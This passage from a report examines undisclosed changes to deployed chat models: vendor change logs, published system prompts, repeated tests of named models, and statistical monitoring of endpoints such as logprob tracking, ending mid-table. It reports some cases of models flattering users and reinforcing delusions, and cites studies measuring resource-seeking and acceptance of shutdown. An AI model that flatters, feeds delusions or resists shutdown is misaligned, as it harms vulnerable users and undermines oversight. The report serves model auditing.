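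The notice users get varies more than this rule suggests. On January 29, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. In May it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and about 30 for GPT-4.5. (Its two logs gave dates for GPT-4.5 that were a day apart.) On November 23 it announced a target date of December 23 for removing GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary ChatGPT use, 167 days after launch. OpenAI also gave about a month's notice for its older voice modes, from November 10 to December 11, according to its *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of a combined feed for ChatGPT and the API.

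When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and later GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged at the time, so researchers could keep testing those models there. But the API versions aren't necessarily the ones ChatGPT users had.

### How often published system prompts change

Anthropic's archive of prompts for the Claude apps goes back to July 2024. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's System prompt updates* (2025) drew on more than fifteen versions published by late September 2025, roughly one a month across all Claude models.

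Anthropic revises the published prompt of a model already in use less often. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a collection he built to track every dated version. Anthropic updated the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice. It updated the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 once, 95 days after the first version, and had not changed it again by September 2026. The November 9 revision for Claude Opus 5 came 108 days after the original. In the year to November 24, 2026, Anthropic published at least two prompt revisions without renaming the model, on January 18 and November 9. Bigger rewrites tend to come with a new model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the weights.

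Some prompt changes only add recent news. Anthropic suspended access to two models from June 12 to July 1, 2026, because of US export controls. This happened after the end of Claude's training data, so the Opus 5 prompt includes a note about the suspension to keep Claude from denying that it took place (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Some system prompt instructions try to correct a model's habits. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed in April 2026 that the Opus 4.7 prompt no longer included this rule, presumably because the newer model had stopped overusing the words. The rule returned in September in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, with the explanation that Claude is honest by default and such words "come off as disingenuous".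 Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls this a "hot fix", a quick repair for a problem that was either hard to train out of the model or reported too late.

Anthropic also uses system prompt updates to address much more serious problems. Its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 found that their responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and that child safety also needed some improvement. Updates to the app's system prompt had "largely dealt with" these issues. Anthropic added to Fable 5.1's prompt that Claude does not tell someone that self-harm works or helps, even if the person says so first. The API doesn't get these fixes, so good results from a safety test of the app would not show that the API is equally safe.

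Anthropic also deleted a safeguard in that revision. Fable 5's prompt had instructed Claude not to encourage reliance on itself, thank people merely for reaching out, or ask them to keep talking, and Fable 5.1's prompt has no such instructions. Breunig would like to see the data behind the decision. He suggests that the old rule may have made conversations end abruptly or, in the worst case, reduced how much people used Claude. Anthropic did not explain the deletion when it published the new prompt, but people could spot it within days because both prompts were public. They could not have done this with an OpenAI prompt.

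A rule that has stayed the same for months can still change. *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, by jsynowiec, lists the instructions against heavy formatting among Anthropic's "solved problems", which had settled by early 2026. But Anthropic relaxed those instructions in Fable 5.1. The old prompt called for reports and explanations in prose without bullet points unless the user asked for a list, while the new one allows bullet points wherever the content is complex enough for them to help.

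### Prompts that companies do not publish

The published prompts are only part of what Claude receives. Breunig worked from a fuller text of the Fable 5.1 prompt, extracted from the product, that includes rules for web search. Fable 5's rules recommended one search or other tool call for a simple fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. The new rule is "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." A tester who counted Claude's searches before and after the change might well find a difference that the published prompt wouldn't explain.

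Extracted prompts come from the model's own output, so they may contain errors. But other evidence also points to unpublished instructions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its rules for ending an abusive conversation, which the published prompt omits, its answer described separate blocks of instructions for memory, search, file creation and other features. Willison had earlier got Claude to list 23 tools and their descriptions, which Anthropic doesn't publish either.

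Anthropic and xAI both publish the system prompts for their chat products, although Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to do so. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit to them. GitHub keeps a dated history of every edit to a file, so anyone can count the posted revisions. But outsiders can't confirm that xAI's servers use the posted text, or that xAI posts every change when it makes it.

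### Software around coding agents

The harness around a coding agent seems to change faster than a chat prompt. Anthropic keeps separate change logs for its API, its apps and Claude Code. An unofficial tracker, marckrenn's *claude-code-changelog*, saves the prompts and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off, often without a new version) from successive Claude Code releases. One of its examples compares version 2.1.44 with 2.1.45. If Anthropic numbers its versions consecutively, the 2.1 series had gone through about 45 releases by then, though version numbers alone don't give a rate in days.

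The ChatGPT log does give dates for changes to Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. OpenAI announced new Codex features on six days between May 14 and June 25, 2026, about once every eight days. The features included a mode in which the agent keeps working toward a goal until it meets set criteria, and access to Chrome's tools for inspecting web pages. Either could change the agent's score on a test. The log covers only features worth advertising, so OpenAI probably releases new versions more often.

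Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, so Willison's collection leaves them out. Small edits to these prompts can matter a good deal, as when an instruction to be less verbose made Claude Code's work worse. Researchers who report results from a coding agent should therefore record the version of the harness as well as the model, though even that may not be enough if the company can switch features on remotely.

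### How the companies compare

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose different things, and each is more open than the other in some respects.

| | OpenAI's release notes | Anthropic's published app prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Usually the day of the change, but 25 days late for the January cuts to thinking time | On every version |
| Reason | Usually a sentence or two about the aim | Occasionally in the prompt itself |
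| Affected products | Usually named, often with the subscription plans | Claude apps only |
| Test results | Rare | None |
| Old version | Gone from ChatGPT after an update under the same name | Text stays public |

Anthropic's archive of system prompts lets researchers test the effect of a prompt change, which OpenAI's notes don't allow. Through the API, a researcher can give the same Claude snapshot the old prompt, then the new one, and compare the answers. Any consistent difference comes from the prompt, since the weights are the same. The test can't reproduce the app exactly, because some of the app's instructions are unpublished, but it can show whether a particular edit had the effect Anthropic wanted.

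According to Willison, Google and Meta don't publish system prompts for their chat products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the broadest comparison that covers all five companies, scores developers out of 100. xAI scored 14, tied for the lowest, while IBM scored 95. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in the middle.

These scores are a poor measure of how well developers disclose changes. The first edition of the index, in 2023, had separate indicators for whether a developer disclosed how it numbers versions, kept a change log and had a policy for retiring models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition significantly changed the indicators and made some of them harder to meet. The total score also covers many other subjects, so a company can get a middling score whether or not it reports updates promptly.

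The index in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) also assesses only one flagship model per company, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 and Llama 4. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports, and the index team wrote the ones for Anthropic and xAI. Openness about prompts is evidently a poor guide to openness in general, since xAI posted its chat prompts but tied for last, and Anthropic, which has the largest archive of prompts, did not submit a report.

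### What the logs leave out

Some change log entries are too vague to test. On November 5, 2024, OpenAI announced that it had updated GPT-4o mini for ChatGPT users but didn't say what had changed. On April 25, 2025, it described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Four days later it withdrew the update because the model had become too agreeable. Nobody could have predicted that problem from the April 25 description. OpenAI presumably hadn't noticed it either, so more candor would not have been enough to reveal it, but a published comparison of old and new answers might have been.

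The logs also only partly show which users get which version, and a tester with one account sees only one combination of model, settings and safeguards. OpenAI doesn't report how many people are in its experiments with thinking times, or which settings they get. When GPT-6.1 Terra came out on October 26, 2026, OpenAI warned that "some" Plus and Pro users might see it in their default presets in place of GPT-6.1 Sol. Two people with the same subscription could therefore get different models without changing any settings. The October 29 update to GPT-6 applied to free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the fallback model that takes over once they reach their message limit. Since January 2026 ChatGPT has also estimated whether a user is under 18, and some adults get the stricter safeguards for teenagers by mistake.

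OpenAI's routing of sensitive chats in September 2025 shows how hard it can be to say whether a change was silent. None of the three entries in OpenAI's model log for that month mentions routing. Nick Turley explained it publicly after GPT-4o users noticed that some of their messages were going to another model and reacted strongly. The log first mentions the practice on October 3, when OpenAI wrote that it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models and had discussed this in "a recent blog". OpenAI had therefore given some public notice, but a user who relied on the model log would have learned of the routing only when OpenAI was already changing it.

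From October 3, ChatGPT sent sensitive messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI wrote that this version did "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on such messages but gave no results. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, which helps only people who already suspect a switch. The practice continued after GPT-5. When OpenAI ended automatic switching to Thinking for Plus and Pro users in September 2026, it said ChatGPT could still switch models for safety purposes.

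Anthropic gives users clearer notice in a similar situation. Safety classifiers move about 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, and the user gets a notification. Boris Cherny of Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were "trigger-happy". Users can at least tell which model answered, and testers can exclude those answers or analyze them separately.

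### Why companies hold back detail

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation of a model update on August 12, 2024, in an entry that jokingly began "Bug fixes and performance improvements". It said it had updated GPT-4o because experiments and feedback showed that users tended to prefer the new version. The company wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was "an ongoing area of research in itself". It also said that its staff were constantly adding good training data, removing bad data and trying new methods.

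This excuse is reasonable for a retrained model, whose behavior can shift in many small ways that nobody intended. OpenAI's descriptions have also become more specific since then. In March 2026, for example, it quoted the teaser phrases that it wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to use less. But the excuse doesn't apply to system prompts or settings. A system prompt is text, so OpenAI could have published the January 22 version next to the old one, as Anthropic does with its own prompts. The thinking-time cuts were changes to a setting, so OpenAI could have reported the size of each cut on the day it was made, without any research into how to describe a model's behavior.

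*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that incentives partly explain this, because major companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little to gain from being highly transparent. Such incentives could explain why the logs report most changes in a sentence or two and rarely include the old version or a measurement. This is a conjecture, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given commercial interest as a reason.

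## Repeated tests of the same named model, weeks or months apart

Change logs cover only what a company chooses to report. Outsiders can look for other changes by asking a model the same questions weeks or months apart and comparing the answers. Researchers have found some large shifts this way, though several of the best-known results have explanations other than a silent update.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

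*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including math problems, medical exam questions, coding and visual puzzles. Performance improved on some tasks and worsened on others. GPT-4's accuracy at counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle, fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 30.6% to 48.2%. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June but did better on questions that required combining several facts.

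The prime-number test drew the most attention. GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in the first version of the paper, and from 84.0% to 51.1% in a later version. The figures differ because the researchers changed the questions. The first test used only prime numbers, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite" (not prime). The later test used 500 primes and 500 composites.

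The two halves are equal in size, so overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each. If GPT-4's accuracy on the primes was still 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June, its accuracy on the composites must have been 70.4% in March (2 × 84.0 − 97.6) and 99.8% in June (2 × 51.1 − 2.4).

| GPT-4 version | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
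| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version called almost every number composite, so it got almost every answer wrong on a list of primes and about half right, the same as guessing, on a list of half primes and half composites.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out the problem with the all-prime list soon after the first version appeared. They also objected to the coding test, which counted an answer as a success only if it ran exactly as written. The June models more often put formatting marks around their code, so correct code could fail. More broadly, they argued that the study confused capability (what a model can do) with behavior (what it does when given a particular prompt).

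Even allowing for these objections, GPT-4's behavior did change. The prompt asked the models to think step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged 4 characters, barely enough for a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the drop came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction. This doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic, but a business whose software relied on that prompt would have started getting more wrong answers.

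Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, both of which OpenAI offered at the time. Later papers often cite the study as evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same, but it is less relevant to silent updates than those citations suggest. Customers using an alias that moved from one snapshot to the other would have seen the whole change at once, while those who had pinned the March snapshot would have seen none of it.

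### ChatGPT and delusions, August and October 2025

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a large change under the same model name. They tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking in long conversations, using 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. The messages cover conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience. In one, the user has slept for two hours, believes elevators respond to their thoughts, and wants a plan for using this state. Another model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns.

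Graders checked each reply for four negative behaviors (flattery, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing delusions) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the conversation, moving to a safer subject and referring the user to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the score is the average total strength per reply.

SpiralBench had results for gpt-5-chat-latest from mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API name in early October. The model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, but by October positive behavior outweighed negative by a similar margin. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. The scores of chatgpt-4o-latest stayed about the same between the two dates, so the simulated user and the grader are unlikely to have caused the reversal.

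The change probably wasn't silent, because the likeliest explanation is an update that OpenAI logged on October 3. That update was meant to improve how GPT-5 Instant responds to distress, which is close to what SpiralBench measures. It also affected the tested model, since gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time. However, the paper dates its tests only to "early October", so they may have begun before the update.

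Kirgis and colleagues showed that one alias changed at least once in about two months, for the better, and probably in an update that OpenAI had announced. This is too little to support their conclusion that work on testing models for safety is "practically for naught" because the deployed model can change the next day. Their result is better evidence that a log entry reveals little about the size of a change. A reader could not have known from OpenAI's statement that it had improved the handling of distress that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed.

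The sample was also small, with 14 conversations per model on each date, and included only one style of simulated user. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviors. In October they found about 2.6 times as much positive behavior as negative, a less lopsided result than GPT-5's. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than the factor of ten.

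### The gap between the app and the API

Kirgis and colleagues also ran the same 14 scenarios in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants copied each message across by hand. The table shows the human graders' scores per reply.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative behavior | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Positive behavior | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

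GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, where its score for referring users to outside help was 40 times as high. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed, with the API version showing more of the positive behaviors. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, negative behavior fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API and 3.3 in the app, so a researcher who tested only the API would have seen roughly twice the improvement that occurred in the app.

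The study can't show which layer caused the gap. By October OpenAI was sending some sensitive messages in the app to other models, so part of the app's score may come from a different model. Whatever the cause, a repeat test has to use the same route, API or app, both times. An API test in August followed by an app test in October could show a large difference even if the model hadn't changed.

### Tests of pinned snapshots

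Model aliases are meant to point to new versions over time, so a change in behavior is more surprising under a dated or otherwise fixed identifier. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such changes.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) has the longest interval between tests. Facchini tested the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on September 14, 2025, and again exactly a year later. The model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. On each date, Facchini ran 216 founder profiles 25 times each, making 5,400 calls. In 2025 the model gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to those from less prestigious universities. A year later this premium was about a fifth smaller.

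The prompts didn't cause the difference, because the prompt files from the two dates are byte-for-byte identical. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. Facchini calculated that this many calls were enough to detect a change in the education effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The study has two weaknesses. In 2025 the program didn't record which model the server reported using, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence of the first model's identity is the code that requested it. There was also no second run in September 2025, so it is unclear how much results differed between sessions at the time. Facchini suggests that OpenAI changed its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, but calls this an interpretation, and developed the hypothesis only after collecting both sets of data. The study is good evidence that the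 results shifted but provides little evidence of the cause.

Of the four models Facchini started with, only GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that the study used. From October 8, 2026, Google also routed requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a newer model, gemini-3.8-flash, and it documented the substitution.

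Over shorter intervals, pinned models have mostly looked stable. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026), a paper mainly about how to write coding prompts, includes a repeat test of the snapshot gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 on 164 programming tasks. The model solved 93% in April and May and 92% in August. Its results improved on one task and got worse on three. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 points to a gain of 1, which rules out a big loss of coding ability. The tasks don't measure tone or bias, so either could have changed.

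*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a test in which models shopped online, choosing between products whose position, badges and other attributes varied. The researchers ran it in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant drift, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for products in the top row grew by a statistically significant amount. That could be a real change, but the researchers compared several preferences for each of three models, and with that many comparisons, at least one result could easily be significant by chance.

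GPT-4.1 therefore looked stable over about seven weeks in 2025 and different after a year. These results are compatible, because OpenAI may have changed something after September 2025, or changed something that affects judgments about founders but not choices between mousepads.

### Identical prompts, different answers

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how easily ordinary randomness can be mistaken for drift. Huang studied how question wording affects models' answers to moral dilemmas and, as part of that work, sent 920 prompts to each of three models twice, with identical wording, days or weeks apart.

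| Model | Time between runs | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's average position across the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1 within two weeks, although one in seven of its answers changed. The changes went in both directions and canceled out. A count of changed answers alone could therefore have suggested an update. The averages for the two Claude models moved by no more than 0.007. But the result for one of Luna's dilemmas shifted by 0.17 between the two rounds of testing, so a tester who had used only that dilemma might have reported a substantial drift.

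Huang documents drift in a Claude 4.6 model whose identifier did not change. If Anthropic kept its promise not to alter the weights or configuration behind a model ID, the cause was probably in its serving infrastructure, but outsiders cannot check this.

### The GPT-4o result that went to zero

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) is the most dramatic report about a pinned snapshot and also the least convincing. The study used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. Another model answered tasks using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step or reasoning by analogy, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a baseline. A program gave a strategy more weight when its answer won and less when it lost.

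Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The program therefore trained one set of weights on visual tasks alone, w_V, and another set on text tasks first and visual tasks afterwards, w_TV. The coupling coefficient is the distance between them:

γ = ‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖

In May 2026, eight runs gave an average of 1.18, and every run was above 0.7. When Liu repeated the experiment in June, all eight runs gave zero, which means that the earlier training on text made no difference. Liu writes that the "only plausible explanation" is a silent model update.

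Another plausible explanation is that the proxy Liu used to reach GPT-4o, a third-party service that passes requests on to OpenAI, returned errors or unreadable verdicts, so the program never updated the weights. The program picks strategies at random, so two training runs with real verdicts should almost never end with identical weights, let alone eight times in a row. A separate GPT-4o run in the same paper ended with perfectly even weights and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded it as a data artifact.

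On June 27, Liu tried the same snapshot through a different service and again got strong coupling, averaging about 1.0 to 1.25 from text to visual tasks. If OpenAI had silently updated the snapshot, it would have had to reverse the update within weeks or serve different versions through different routes. A fault at the proxy is a simpler explanation. Liu's advice to record the judge's version and repeat the baseline every month is sensible either way, and testers should also record the access route.

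### Daily tests of chatbots in autumn 2026

Two tests a year apart can show that something changed, but not when or how many times. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chat app setups twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026: Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort levels. In a fresh temporary chat each time, each setup scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, on a scale from −5 to 5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms.

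Most of the variation was ordinary run-to-run variation. Two runs of the same setup on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per presidential action. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because the items came in a new order each day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every setup except Mistral's. After nearly a month, the Claude and Gemini setups still gave answers closer to their own earlier ones than to those another company's model gave on the same day.

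Against this background, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services:

- **Mistral's Vibe, from September 27.** Mistral moved the account to a new version of the app. Comments on the presidential actions grew from about 31 characters to 90, and average confidence in those scores fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. Mistral's release notes had announced a phased migration, but the app itself showed little more than a renamed option at first.
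- **Claude Sonnet 5, on six days between September 18 and 24.** When asked, the model gave August 2026 as the end of its training data, instead of the usual January. On the same days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. On September 22, in the middle of this period, the January date and the usual style both came back for a day.
- **Claude Opus 5, on five days between September 15 and 21.** Both effort levels became more neutral. The share of presidential actions that got a score of zero rose to 8% at one level and 14% at the other, from 0.3% and 2.5% on the other days before September 22. The answers returned to normal on September 22, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

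A model's own account of its training data is unreliable, but it is hard to explain why that account changed at the same time as the length of the comments unless Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration on those days. The timing of the two Claude episodes suggests they were related to the coming release, though nothing confirms this. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month.

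Web access is another possible cause, since the apps could search for news and the US midterm elections were approaching. It could account for some of the slow drift, but it explains the sudden shifts poorly. Most of the presidential actions were years old, and no news story would make a chatbot more neutral about four administrations for five scattered days and then stop. News also wouldn't triple the length of Mistral's comments overnight. However, Vasilyev didn't control whether the apps searched, so Anthropic might have changed the search tool rather than the model, which would still change the service for users.

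Vasilyev found the five days of the Opus episode by looking at the data, then ran a fairer test that compared all days before the Opus 5.5 release with all days from it onward. Of 12 measures, 11 differed significantly. But the test treats the days as interchangeable, and neighboring days on one service tend to resemble each other, which makes such results look stronger than they are. The Opus case still has some independent support, since both effort levels moved together throughout the month.

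Longer studies have found a similar mixture of gradual and sudden changes. According to Vasilyev's summary, Sarah Cen and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. Some of the abrupt changes they saw coincided with known model updates, and others had no known cause. Bruno Nogueira and colleagues put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found a small shift to the political right, often when a new model was released, and more hedging over time.

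These studies cover more models or longer periods than the others, but they focus mainly on politics. A daily political survey would not detect a change that affected only medical advice or code.

### What a good repeat test needs

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Chen and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues and several others do not state the smallest change their tests could have detected. Without that number, a finding of "no drift" might mean that the model was stable or that the test was too crude to detect a change.

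Kaplan checked his method by creating drift on purpose. He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He then tested the models on unrelated matters, such as whether they would seek more resources than a task needed, accept being shut down, or refuse harmful requests. Because he knew how much harmful training each model had received, he could see whether the test detected it.

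Every model answered every question twice on the same day, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On the questions about seeking resources, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point gap between June and July would be very little evidence of a real change. The test wrongly indicated a real difference in 2 out of 40 cases, as expected with a 5% error rate.

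Kaplan also found that the same unmodified model's score could differ by up to 3 points between server instances. Customers of a commercial API can't choose the server, which is another reason to spread the repeats over different hours.

If an AI model grades the answers, its grading needs to be repeated too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that on one set of questions, two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet reversed 3.6% to 5.2% of their verdicts when rerun. In Kaplan's study, the grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time on a second pass, and most of the noise came from the tested models. Asking more questions therefore improved precision more than a better grader would have.

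Repeated tests need fixed settings because the same weights could pass or fail depending on whether reasoning is on. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen on data that was 75% harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the first copy gave the desired answer about resources 30 points less often than the second. With reasoning on, the gap was only 1 point, which is within the noise.

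Companies adjust reasoning effort in live products, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2's thinking times in January 2026. A tester who leaves reasoning effort at the default may mistake a new default for a new model, while testing only with reasoning on may miss a change in the weights. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off, and reporting how much reasoning the model was allowed to use.

Scoring each behavior separately can reveal changes that an overall score hides. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven traits. The overall score of the model with the most harmful training fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its score on seeking resources fell by about 18 points. Averaging over seven traits shrinks a change in one of them to a seventh of its size, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

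**A stated smallest detectable change.** Kaplan defines this as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It is 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the measured difference:

smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and changes of 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more.

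Changes in rare behaviors take far more data to detect than changes in common ones. Telling a misbehavior rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, for example, takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the smallest change Kirgis and colleagues could have detected. The human graders' October score for GPT-5's negative behavior through the API, 1.95 per reply, has a standard error of 0.65. If the August score was equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is 0.65 × √2, or about 0.92, and the smallest detectable change is about 2.6, which is larger than the October score itself. The study could have detected a complete reversal, but it would have missed most smaller updates.

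A result of "no change" should also come with an estimate of how large a change the test could have missed. For the Qwen model with 75% harmful training and reasoning on, Kaplan reports that any drift on the resource questions was probably within 3 points in either direction, so readers can judge whether a change of that size would matter. This limit applies only to the setting tested, as the 30-point drop with reasoning off shows.

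Kaplan hasn't yet tried the method on a commercial model or a real provider update. His questions also look like test questions, so the method could fail on a model that answers such questions differently. But the arithmetic applies to any repeated test. If the model advises caution about ibuprofen 80% of the time, someone who asks 50 times in June and 50 times in July can reliably detect only a change of at least about 22 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point change would require asking that one question about 1,000 times each month. The cost of testing at this scale is one reason some researchers monitor the probabilities of individual tokens instead.

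## Continuous monitoring of model endpoints for undisclosed changes

A fault that lasts a week can fall between two monthly tests. Catching it requires daily or hourly testing, and most benchmarks are too expensive to run that often. In 2025 Jacob Phillips ran DailyBench, which put five models through a set of standard benchmarks four times a day. It cost $5 a day, and according to Chauvin and colleagues the project ended after 40 days because of the expense. A full year would have cost about $365 per model. Newer methods can cost less than a dollar a year because they check only whether an endpoint still responds as it did before, without measuring quality. One token per request is often enough for that check.

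### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this check into a standard statistical problem. For any prompt, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer. Testers can't see these probabilities directly, but they can collect a sample of answers on each of two dates and test whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. The same method can compare two companies that host the same model. If the weights are public, testers can also run the model themselves and compare an endpoint's answers with those from their own copy.

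A permutation test estimates how large a difference chance alone could produce between two groups of answers. It pools the answers, randomly splits them into two new groups and measures the difference. After many random splits, the p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the original one. With a cutoff of 5%, the test gives a false alarm in about one of every twenty comparisons where both original groups come from the same distribution.

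Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, with an average of ten continuations per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long. To compare two continuations, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They tested the method on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantizing the weights or adding a watermark. The median power was 77.4%, so the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four.

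"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and some were further from the original than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. The study compared hosts at one time, so it doesn't give a rate of change, but it shows that a model's name was a poor guide to what customers were getting.

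The test seems to be less reliable for small models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on models with 8-bit weights and found that for the smaller ones, the test's power was usually close to 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large, even at a reputable host such as Together AI.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) instead compare the style of longer texts in *You've Changed*. They had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. A standard test for comparing distributions could tell the models apart. But these models were clearly different, and a monitor also has to detect much smaller changes.

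### Logprob tracking, step by step

Reading an answer reveals only which token the model picked. Some APIs also return log probabilities (logprobs) for the leading candidates, including those the model didn't pick, so each request provides much more information. Logprob tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025, uses these numbers as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the logprobs of the top candidates. Depending on the provider, the API returns between 5 and 20 of them.
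2. Repeat the request to get the same number of readings from each of the two periods.
3. If a token is missing from a reading because it fell outside the top candidates, give it the lowest logprob in that reading, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's logprob within each period.
5. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
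6. Run a permutation test on S.

If ā_i is the average logprob of token i and n is the number of tokens, then

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|

Averaging is necessary because logprobs vary between identical requests, for the reasons given earlier, such as batching. Here is a small example with made-up numbers, two tokens and four readings from each month:

| Token | June readings | June average | July readings | July average | Difference |
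|---|---|---|---|---|---|
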